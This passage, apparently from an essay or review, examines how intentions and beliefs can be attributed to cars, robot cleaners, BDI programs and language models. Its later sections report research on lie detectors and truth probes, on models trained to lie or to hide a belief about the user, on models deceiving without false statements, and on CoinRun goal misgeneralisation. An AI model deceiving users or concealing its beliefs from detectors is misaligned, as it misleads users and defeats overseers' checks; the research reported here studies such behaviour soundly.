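In the original run, the three cars were almost impossible to tell apart. A single variation in which the driver's choices mattered more clearly separated them. One accident can therefore reveal little, even to an investigator who has the car's complete policy and a perfect model of the street.

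The variations all end in a collision too, so the quotient measures how a car behaves on the way to a crash, not how often it crashes. A high quotient also doesn't show that the crash was the aim. A car whose only aim was to reach the end of the street quickly would seldom brake, which would make it more likely to hit people. Similarly, if a cleaner can reach its dock only by crossing a rug, its quotient for crossing the rug will be about as high as its quotient for docking.

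Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intention because they don't know the agent's beliefs. Someone who intends a result must believe that their actions are a good way to achieve it. If Car 1 mistook the pedestrian for a shadow, it could have the same policy and the same quotient of 0.84 without intending to hit anybody.

### From the quotient to a standard of proof

Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), develops the method further. It gives three reasons why an agent might intend something and still fall short of the best policy for achieving it. Its training may have ended too soon, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have trained in a world slightly different from the one it now acts in. Car 2's middling score could come from any of these, or from indifference to the pedestrian. The thesis also notes that an agent acting at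 random might score highly by chance.

It proposes adjusting the thresholds to the legal standard that applies. A criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, would require a higher quotient than a civil court, which decides on the balance of the evidence. This would make the choice of threshold explicit, but a quotient of 0.84 still wouldn't mean that the car is 84% likely to have intended the crash.

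The thesis also defines commitment, which Bratman considers essential to intention. An agent counts as committed to an event if, from some step of the run onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the event is still possible and not yet practically certain. Taken literally, this is too easy to satisfy. Every run that ends in a collision passes, because the starting step can be the last one, when the collision is already certain and the quotient need not be high. The definition would be more useful if the agent had to meet the condition from an early step.

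### Would it adapt?

Both devaluation and the intention quotient assume we have already found an agent to test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests how to find one. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle square of a row of three. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

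An experimenter can now change the odds. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this should choose left. If the ice is so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four, it should head away from where the cheese is likely to be. A mouse that simply likes going right would not adjust its choice to either change.

The same approach can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The cleaner's owner could similarly fit a battery that charges equally well anywhere in the house. If the robot still changes its route whenever somebody moves the dock, it seems to be seeking the dock itself rather than the power.

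Kenton and colleagues contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Nothing could reduce the flow of water better, but the rock wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices could misclassify such a rock as an agent, because it is based only on what a system actually does.

A thermostat fails the test as well. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in cold rooms. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most machines that learn from rewards. The training process adapts, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because nothing changes it after training.

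Dretske's conditions seemed to exclude the ten thousand cleaners that received copies of one robot's learned values, because they hadn't done the learning. Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a different answer, which depends on whether the cleaners can still adapt. If an engineer swaps the wires to the wheels, so that "left" turns the robot right, a copy that has stopped learning will drive away from the kitchen every time, but one that still learns will correct itself after some wasted trips. So would a cleaner that plans on a map and checks which way it has turned.

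The answer also depends on which features of the world the tester includes. If the tester includes contact with the dock but leaves out the battery's charge, the procedure will label contact as the robot's goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice. They also assume that agents choose the best policy after every change, and that the tester can make any necessary change in a way the agent can notice.

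### Separating aims from side effects

The case of the hurried car raised the problem of distinguishing what an agent aims at from what it merely causes. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) address this by comparing the agent's action with an alternative. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome from some *other* action would make that other action at least as good for the agent.

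In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even though he knows that he will.

Agents often have more than one aim. Suppose a robot cleaner assigns a value of 5 to a full battery, 5 to a clean patch of floor beside the dock, and −2 to the trip to the kitchen. The trip will also wake the cat, to which the robot assigns 0. Going achieves both aims, so it is worth 5 + 5 − 2 = 8.

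| Guaranteed even if the robot stays in the hall | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8 |
| The cat wakes | 0 | 8 |
| The battery is full | 5 | 8 |
| The battery is full and the floor is clean | 10 | 8 |

Neither a full battery nor a clean floor is enough on its own to make staying as good as going, but the two together are. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes *Y* for which

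E[*U* | going] ≤ E[*U* | staying, with *Y* fixed as if the robot had gone]

where E[*U*] is the value the agent expects. They also require that no smaller set would do. This excludes the cat, because we could remove "the cat wakes" from any such set without changing the result. The robot intends both to recharge and to clean the floor.

The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip getting them if they were guaranteed. An agent can't intend an outcome it doesn't think it can influence. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the app's recommendation program benefits from the extra viewing time but doesn't intend it, since the extra viewing would have happened whatever the program recommended.

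Beliefs matter here, as they did for Car 1. In an example Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle *by* running this person over. The definition helps less with Davidson's climber, who knew whom he was holding. It applies to the outcomes of an action the agent chose, and the climber didn't choose to loosen his grip.

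### Moving the coin

We usually can't observe a machine's values and beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If the policy changes, the agent intended that outcome, either alone or along with the others that the tester had to guarantee at the same time. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent does the best it can after every change the tester makes, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

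They apply it to a well-known 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going for the coin and going for the end of the level earned the same rewards. The program learned to play well. When the experimenters then put the coin elsewhere, the program ran to the end of the level without collecting it. Its policy stayed the same even when the coin was right in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not its goal, or at least not a sufficient reason for what it did. A program trained with coins in many places did go for the coin wherever it was.

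Moving the coin separated two goals that training had not separated, just as an evening with a full battery separates a robot whose goal is to get power from one whose goal is to clean up dirt. But a program whose goal is to reach the end of the level and one that just runs to the right would both ignore the coin. To tell them apart, we would need a level that doesn't end on the right.

The behavioural version can't always show which consideration prompted an action, either. For example, the cleaner that reads its dirt sensor only if it has enough charge will stay in the hall only if we guarantee both a full battery and a clean floor. If we guarantee just one, it still leaves to deal with the other, so by this test it intends both to clean and to charge. But when its battery is low, it doesn't read the dirt sensor, so dirt can't have prompted it to leave.

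Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it that a user thought he was having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew an aspirin, and it urged him to call an ambulance. When they added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised him to chew the aspirin. This is evidence that it gave its first answer in order to get him medical help. In another test, they gave it the goal of making a user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

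The test went wrong in another case. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. By a simple application of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it, because it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. The tester meant the added sentence to change only the outcome, but Ward and colleagues suggest two other effects it may have had. It may have changed GPT-4's beliefs, if GPT-4 had not recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or GPT-4 may have known all along, and the sentence changed its priorities by making it give more weight to avoiding harm.

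### What the tests assume

Similar accidents can happen in every test described here, because each one involves changing the world to learn about the agent. The thirsty rats didn't know what sucrose was worth to them, Car 1 may not have recognised the pedestrian, and the mouse has to learn that the ice has got worse. The general problem, as Bennett (1991) puts it in *How to read minds in behavior*, is that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa.

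A tester can check some of these assumptions separately. The experimenters offered their rats both foods after the test to check that the rats' tastes had changed. With the cleaner, we could install a second, working dock further away to find out whether it has detected that the first is dead. If it goes to the second dock instead, it must have detected the difference. If it doesn't, it may have missed the change, be unable to plan the longer route, or be acting from habit. Another experiment could separate these explanations, but it would need its own assumptions about what the cleaner can detect and how well it plans.

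No series of such experiments would rule out the artificial goals that McGregor and colleagues constructed, because those goals fit a machine's entire policy. A cleaner with a long enough stored list, including entries for dead docks and swapped wheels, would also pass every test.

Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment can prove or refute a claim about intention, but they defend their criteria as useful in practice. They worry more about explaining away every failed test by supposing that the animal had some further belief. Nothing could then count against intention, and we would have no grounds for denying it to a sunflower that turns towards the light. They also think natural surroundings are the wrong place to test for intention, because evolution has made even unthinking behaviour seem sensible there. Similarly, a manufacturer designs a robot cleaner to behave sensibly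 in ordinary homes, so an owner who wants to know whether it is trying to recharge will learn more by watching what it does when the dock is unplugged than by watching another year of normal use.

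## Can we settle the matter by looking inside the machine or asking it?

An owner who unplugs the dock learns about the cleaner's aims only indirectly, and the result depends on what the cleaner has detected. But some robots run programs that keep a list called "intentions", and other machines can answer questions about their aims in fluent English. Reading the list or asking the machine might seem to make the experiments unnecessary.

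### Programs that store intentions

Programmers have built machines around beliefs, desires and intentions since the 1980s, partly under the influence of Bratman's work on planning. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe one such program for managing air traffic, which was then being tested at Sydney airport. They define each attitude by what it does in the program. *Beliefs* are the component that holds information about the likely state of the world. It can be a single variable or a large database, and the program updates it after each observation. *Desires* are the program's objectives, which may conflict. *Intentions* are the course of action it has chosen.

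Rao and Georgeff include intentions because the world can change while a program is still acting on its last decision. If the wind shifts, the best landing order may change. Working out a new order after every shift takes too long, but if the program never does so, it ends up following an outdated order. A stored intention lets the program keep to its current order until something important changes.

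Programs can differ in how firmly they hold their intentions. A "blindly committed" cleaner would refuse to accept that the dock had moved if this conflicted with its trip to the kitchen. A "single-minded" one would accept that it had moved and abandon the trip. An "open-minded" one would also abandon the trip if its desires changed.

Many of these programs choose from a library of plans. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) gives the general form of a plan in AgentSpeak, a language for writing such programs. Each plan has a goal, some conditions that usually stand for beliefs, and a list of actions. A cleaner's plan for the goal "recharge" might have the conditions "the dock is in the kitchen" and "the kitchen door is open", and the actions "drive to the kitchen" and "drive onto the dock".

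### One turn of the cycle

Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, set out the whole cycle of such a program. It stores each intention as a stack of plans, with the one it is working on at the top. Suppose the cleaner is following a plan for clean floors, which includes the rule "if the charge becomes low, recharge". One turn of the cycle would then go like this:

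1. The gauge reads "low". The belief store doesn't contain "the charge is low", so the program adds it and records the change as an event.
2. The program checks whether it has already achieved any of its current goals, so that it can drop them. The floors are still dirty, so it drops nothing.
3. It takes up the event, finds the rule about low charge, and makes "recharge" the next item.
4. "Recharge" is a goal, so the program looks for plans that serve it and whose conditions match its beliefs. It finds the kitchen plan and puts it on top of the stack.
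5. It carries out the first action in that plan, which is to drive to the kitchen.

An engineer who paused the robot in the hall could read its intention directly:

| Position in the stack | Goal | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Recharge | Drive onto the dock |
| Bottom | Clean floors | Finish the hall |

### What the stored item proves

Suppose there was also dirt beside the dock that evening. The stack shows that the robot set out to recharge and not to clean the kitchen. This largely meets Davidson's challenge to say which of two suitable reasons an agent acted on. We don't need to watch the robot on other evenings, and the answer would be the same even if it would have gone to the kitchen for the dirt alone.

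The stack is good evidence because of what the stored goal does, whatever it is called. If we followed McDermott's advice and renamed "recharge" as "G0034", an engineer could still work out what it was, because the program adds it when the charge is low, every plan that serves it ends at a charger, and the program drops it once the battery is full. If the owner fitted a fresh battery during the trip, the robot would go back to cleaning.

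Bordini and colleagues point out that many programs of this type store "intentions" that lack such a role. The programmer can attach a plan directly to an event, such as "when the charge becomes low, drive to the kitchen and onto the dock". While the plan runs, the program lists it as an intention but records no goal, so the purpose of the trip remains "in the mind of the designer". If the owner fitted a fresh battery halfway through the trip, this robot would still drive to the dock. Bordini and colleagues therefore propose that every plan should have an explicit goal, with any reactions to events inside it.

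A cleaner that stores its goal comes closer to having an intention in Bratman's sense, because it keeps to the goal and puts its other plans on hold. But a programmer decided that a low charge calls for recharging, so on Dretske's view the reason is still the programmer's. Rao and Georgeff's definition of belief is also so easy to satisfy that a single variable can count as one. We can learn from the code exactly what a stored item does, but we need a philosophical argument about whether that is enough for a belief or an intention.

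### Reading a network that nobody labelled

If a neural network controls the cleaner, there may be no list of goals to print. Most research on reading attitudes from networks concerns language models. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a series of layers, which adjust them based on the earlier words. It uses the final list to estimate which word is likely to come next. Meta's LLaMA 30b has 60 layers and 33 billion adjustable numbers, none of which is labelled as a belief.

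A *probe* is a small, separate classifier trained to detect one feature in a model's internal activity. To make a probe for truth, researchers run many statements through the model and record its activity at one layer, as a list of numbers, for the last word of each statement. The probe receives only these numbers, not the statement. The simplest probes multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers adjust the weights until this value is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

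In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods on LLaMA 30b. The first, by Azaria and Mitchell, used thousands of labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on some topics and tested them on another, then on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
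|---|---|---|
| Original statements on a new topic | 81–83% correct | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, after training on other topics without negations | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on all the original statements and the other topic's negations | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get only about 18% of the negated facts right, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right about the original statement. The probes did better than 18%, but they were clearly not detecting whether the model treated a statement as true.

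The second method, by Burns and colleagues, doesn't need labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trains the probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Here *p*⁺ is the probe's value for the statement and *p*⁻ its value for the negation. The first term is small if the two values add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small if one of the values is close to 0. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 give a total of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001.

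A probe can also reach 0.0001 by giving 0.99 to every statement without a "not" and 0.01 to every statement with one. At the model's last layer, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this, averaging 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones. They correctly classified statements as true or false only 55% of the time.

These results concern methods from 2022 and 2023, and researchers responded by looking for signals that also work for negations and other combinations of sentences. A more general difficulty is that researchers can still label only statements whose truth is uncontroversial, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that scores well may be detecting any of these properties instead of truth.

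### Finding a belief takes more than a correlation

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of whatever their uncle says, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecaster does very well using only information from the uncle, but the forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he buys shares according to his own bad predictions.

A probe could mislead us about a cleaning robot in the same way. Suppose the kitchen is bright, so more light reaches the robot's camera when the kitchen door is open. A probe could learn to tell from the network's activity whether the door is open, even if the network uses brightness only to adjust the camera, not to choose a route. The robot would contain information about the door, but that information wouldn't function as a belief.

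In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for a belief-like state, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence doesn't change the result. It should take the same form across subjects, and the model should use it when generating text.

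We can test the last requirement by changing the inner state and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then altering its internal activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves from the "true" side to the "false" side. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark applied a similar intervention to a model that had to say whether statements were true.

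Such tests are harder to interpret than they sound, because a belief affects behaviour only in combination with a goal. Herrmann and Levinstein note that an honest model and a deceptive one would both perform better with more true beliefs, but their outputs would be very different. They also accept that some models may track truth in several ways, with no single signal for a probe to detect.

Later experiments change a model's beliefs by training it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses work by Slocum and colleagues (2025), who wrote documents about a fictional world in which a false claim is true, trained a model on them, and then questioned it. The model sometimes seemed to acquire the belief, but less often when the claim was implausible. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained models to believe that the user was of a particular gender but not to say so,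 and the belief still affected what the models did. This is better evidence than a model's assertion, but training changes many numbers at once and doesn't show which of them carry the belief.

Correlations can still mislead researchers. *Did you lie?* compares several lie detectors on models that researchers had either told to lie or trained to lie. The detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector that relied on internal activity did much worse when the lying came from training. Perhaps those detectors were responding partly to the instruction. Berger found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) that some models can reliably deceive people without saying anything false, so even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some attempts to mislead.

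### Is it an empirical question?

Some critics think such experiments are pointless because a language model only predicts the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to achieve it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. Keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict text. But it might not help enough for training to produce anything like beliefs, so they conclude that whether models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

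This seems right as a reply to the critics, but experiments can't settle what counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. They also say they want beliefs to take the same form across subjects partly because that makes beliefs easier to measure. Someone who rejected that requirement could accept all their data and still disagree about whether a model has beliefs.

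Failing to find a signal inside a machine is also weak evidence that it lacks an attitude. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, gives the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can use this pattern to predict its play. But the program may find each of these moves through a separate search of possible continuations, without any part of it representing "discovered attack". On Dennett's view, the pattern could still justify saying that the program likes such attacks, even though there would be no representation of them for a probe to find.

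### Asking the machine

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that a language model examines its inner state when someone asks what it believes. It only has to give an answer that suits the question and its training. People also give unreliable accounts of themselves, but we can compare what they say with what they do.

Smith and colleagues explain why this comparison is difficult with a language model. We can usually work out what an animal believes from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, such as food, safety or a mate. If a hungry dog goes to a cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. Saying that its goal is to reduce its errors in training is like saying that a dog's goal is to spread its genes, which is not something the dog thinks about.

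We may also have no action to compare with the machine's words. If the cleaner announces that its battery is full and then drives to the dock, the trip counts against the announcement. But if a chatbot asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, we have only its words to help us choose between the two statements. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that write software or use other tools, because their actions can contradict what they say.

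A statement can also be a way of getting something. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the second explanation looks better. Similarly, a robot that learned from rewards might say "my battery is low" because people then leave it alone.

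Even a sincere answer may depend on how the conversation began. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and the researchers found it very difficult to get any other answer. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers think that being told it was Qwen changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was sincerely mistaken when it said "I am Qwen" in that conversation, rather than playing a role as it was when told to pretend.

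Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Smith and colleagues consider this written reasoning useful evidence, because models in 2025 struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. But it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

### One robot, three explanations

Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, show how easily a robot can produce explanations of any kind. Their simulated robot, a small wheeled platform, moves around a bookshop and a flat. A language model describes its behaviour in one of three styles, which they match to Dennett's three stances. Here is how it responds when a user sends it to the bed:

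| Style | The robot's explanation |
|---|---|
| Mentalistic | It is heading for a "cozy spot where I can rest and recharge" |
| Goal-based | The goal of the movement is to reach the bed, as the user instructed |
| Mechanistic | It is at *x* = −4.4, *y* = 1.04, and is sending its wheels a speed of −4.4 |

The goal-based explanation is the most accurate. The robot went to the bed because the user told it to, and nothing in the description of the system suggests that it rests there. The mechanistic explanation sounds the most factual but contains two errors. It gives the bed's coordinates, (−4.4, 1.04), as the robot's current position, and it uses one of them as a speed. If the speed is in metres per second, as is usual for such commands, the robot would be moving backwards through the flat at almost 16 kilometres an hour.

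The software contains items called beliefs, desires and intentions, but Pisaneschi and colleagues say that this is a way of organising information, not a claim that the robot has mental states. Each belief has a content, a level of confidence and a source. When the robot says it is 95% confident of its position "based on odometry" (its record of how far its wheels have turned), the sentence seems to report one of these beliefs. The robot's intentions are much simpler than the cleaner's stack. The program turns a desire directly into an intention whenever a suitable action is available, so "I intend to" adds little to "I want to".

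In another scene, a user says the robot looks dirty and suggests a wash at the sink. The robot agrees that it needs one, although none of its listed categories of belief covers dirt. The program logs its beliefs, desires, intentions and actions at every step. An investigator could use this log to check which parts of an explanation correspond to something in the program, which can't be determined from the wording alone.

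Pisaneschi and colleagues propose calling a social robot "interpretable" when it expresses itself in everyday psychological terms. By that standard, the remark about resting in bed makes the robot more interpretable, even though it misleads the user about why the robot went there.

The platform is for experiments on how people respond to the three styles, but Pisaneschi and colleagues present sample scenes and no data from participants. They say that the robot behaves the same way whichever style it uses. Yet the language model that chooses the robot's actions receives the style as an input, so the style could affect what the robot does. Experimenters could avoid this by showing everyone the same video with different explanations.

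### Working out the answer before wording it

A robot can give more reliable explanations if a program works them out from the causes of its decisions. *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) describes a method that builds a causal model from the behaviour tree that controls a robot. To answer a question, the method searches the model for a change that would have led to a different decision, then states the result in a fixed form. A cleaning robot might say, "I went to the kitchen because the charge was low. If it had been fine, I would have carried on cleaning."

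A language model can put the result into more natural English. Love and colleagues found that this gave more accurate explanations than having a language model write the whole answer. The explanation is only as accurate as the causal model, but an engineer can test it by charging the battery and watching what the robot does. The word "I" in the explanation adds no evidence that the low charge was the robot's own reason.

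The fixed form has trouble with the cleaner that checks its battery first but would also have gone to the kitchen for the dirt. Charging the battery would not have kept it in the hall, so the search has to change both conditions, and the explanation would presumably include both. But the causal model also represents which parts of the behaviour tree ran. An explanation that used this information could leave out the dirt, because the robot never checked for it that evening.

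## Why do people see intentions in robots, and does showing them the diagram help?

Most people who meet a robot can't read its program and don't get a reliable explanation from it, so they watch what it does and say what it seems to want. Psychologists have studied how people form these descriptions, and one group of engineers tested whether showing people a live diagram of a robot's decisions changes how they describe it.

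### From moving triangles to robots

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people simple moving shapes, such as circles and triangles. People tend to interpret even these movements as more or less human actions with intentions behind them (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017, *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*). So people may describe a thing as wanting something even if it has no face or body.

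The way a robot moves matters more. Datteri describes a 2007 experiment in which Terada and colleagues explained Dennett's three stances to participants and asked which one best suited a motorised wheelchair. Participants were more likely to choose the intentional stance when the wheelchair reacted to what was going on than when it repeated a movement at intervals. A robot cleaner that turns aside whenever somebody steps in front of it should also seem more purposeful than one that turns every ten seconds.

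Appearance may matter too. Thellman and colleagues mention a brain-imaging study of people watching mouth movements by humans, monkeys and dogs. The same brain areas responded to all three, but the response was weaker when the animal resembled a human less. Datteri discusses another experiment, in which Chaminade and colleagues (2012) had people play rock, paper, scissors against a person, a small humanoid robot that supposedly had a strategy, and a random number generator. Two brain areas associated with thinking about other minds responded only to the person. Later studies partly revised this result. Even if the result holds, it doesn't show what the players thought about the robot, because the experimenters controlled only what they told the players about their opponents.

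One explanation for why people see intentions in robots is that they fall back on what they know best. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, summarise a theory that people are most likely to treat a thing as human if it reminds them of humans, if they need to deal with it efficiently, or if they are lonely or like to feel in control. None of these conditions depends on how the thing works inside.

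People also imagine intentions when an explanation is missing. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch discuss experiments in which a person or a robot offered someone a cookie and two dollars. When an offer is too generous and nobody explains it well, people suspect bad intentions and hidden risks.

### A person and a robot in the kitchen

Thellman and colleagues compared how people judge a human and a robot doing the same things. They showed 90 Swedish university students captioned pictures of "Ellis", who was a woman for 47 of them and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Four captions were positive: Ellis mops the floor, makes a fantastic cake, gets a tip from the dinner guests, and is happy to be in the kitchen. In the other four, Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner, burns the cake, breaks a glass, and is frustrated over cooking.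 The students rated each behaviour on seven-point scales.

On average, participants rated the woman's behaviour 4.14 for how intentional it was and the robot's 4.16. They thought the woman had somewhat more control over what she did (4.61 against 4.08), and the gap was widest for lying and being happy. They also rated how plausibly seven kinds of cause, such as a conscious goal or a temporary state, explained the behaviour. Most of these ratings were similar for the woman and the robot.

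The average intention ratings were equal overall but differed by type of behaviour. The students rated the positive behaviours as more intentional for the woman (5.40) than for the robot (5.00). The equal overall averages imply that the negative behaviours averaged about 2.9 for her and 3.3 for the robot. (One sentence in the paper's results reverses this pattern, but its discussion agrees with the averages.) The students also found a conscious goal a more plausible cause of the burnt cake and the broken glass when the robot was responsible. They seem to have been more willing to excuse a person's accident than a robot's.

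The captions limit what we can learn from this experiment. "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner" already implies that Ellis means to deceive someone, so the students did not have to infer that intention from the robot's behaviour. The experiment shows that people interpret such a sentence in much the same way whether it is about a person or a robot, but not that they would have written the same sentence after watching the robot.

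### Did iCub try to cheat?

Marchesi and colleagues made 34 picture stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, each with three photographs. Under each story, people moved a slider between a mental description of iCub's behaviour and a mechanical one. In one story, iCub is playing cards and leans towards its opponent's hand while the opponent is looking away. The mental description was that iCub "was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards", and the mechanical one was that it "was unbalanced for a moment".

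Of the 106 Italian speakers who took part, 89 had no experience of robots. On a slider from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental), the average score was 40.73, and the averages for single stories ranged from 10 to 78. Among the 89 without experience, 27 (30%) had a personal average above 50. Those 27 averaged only 58 as a group, so they too must have given many mechanical answers. Most people moved the slider well towards one end, but which end depended on the story.

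Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between stories in which iCub is alone and those in which it is with people, but their scores for each story suggest there is one. The 13 stories they list as including a person average 50, and the other 21 average 35. They tested whether answers to stories with the same number of people were correlated, not whether those stories scored higher. The presence of people may make a robot's movements look more intentional, but the descriptions also differed between stories, which could explain some of the gap.

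They tried to make a comparison version with a human actor, but participants found it strange to describe a person in terms such as the calibration of motors. We therefore don't know what score a human would get. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a revised questionnaire for measuring how much people differ in their tendency to choose the mental descriptions.

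### When people explain a robot in their own words

In 2019 Maartje de Graaf and the psychologist Bertram Malle studied how people explain robots' behaviour. Their main conclusion, according to Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, was that people use the same conceptual tools they use to explain human behaviour.

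One of these tools is the distinction between reasons, which people give for intentional acts, and mere causes, which they give for accidents. A speaker can give a reason with or without a mental word such as "thinks" or "wants". "It went to the kitchen because it thought the dock was there" and "It went to the kitchen because the dock is there" can both present the dock as the robot's reason for going, though only the first contains a mental word. Counting mental words would therefore miss some of the attitudes people attribute to robots.

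People sometimes attribute complicated mental states to robots. Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a human trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot. The human moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while Pepper was looking the other way. When explaining Pepper's behaviour, 19% of the viewers said it believed the human was deceiving it. This is a belief about somebody else's intentions, and Thellman and de Graaf doubt that current robots form such beliefs. Viewers who attributed this belief to Pepper were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation, so they apparently meant it literally.

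### The six drives of R5

None of these participants saw how the robot worked. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, showed some observers the robot's plan while it was running. Their robot, R5, is small and cheap, with tracks and a moving head, and its job is to search a space for people. Its program consists of six "drives", each with a priority and a condition that activates it. A higher-priority drive can interrupt a lower-priority one. The drives are listed here from highest to lowest priority.

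| Drive | Condition | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Enough time has passed, R5 is near an obstacle, and it isn't busy confirming that it has found a person | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors are drawing too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head isn't scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
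| Detect Human | R5 has travelled some distance since it last confirmed a person, is near an obstacle, and senses heat | Moves about and shows coloured lights |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors detect something close | Backs away and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | R5 isn't sleeping | Drives around, turning to avoid obstacles |

Some of this behaviour is hard to interpret from outside. R5 sleeps only near obstacles so that nobody trips over it in the middle of the floor. Its coloured lights are meant to get a person to move around in front of it, which keeps setting off its heat sensor. An animal would set off the sensor too, so "Detect Human" describes what the engineers wanted better than what the drive detects.

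The display program, ABOD3, draws the robot's plan as a tree and highlights each part as the robot uses it. Wortham and colleagues hid most of the lower branches, so observers saw little more than the six drives with their names. Nobody explained the diagram to them.

### What changed when people saw the plan

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video included the display. All 45 then described in their own words what the robot was trying to do, why it stopped from time to time, why its lights flashed and what the researcher was doing. A marker who didn't know which video each person had seen scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. Wortham and colleagues dropped the question about stopping because it was ambiguous, which left a maximum score of 6.

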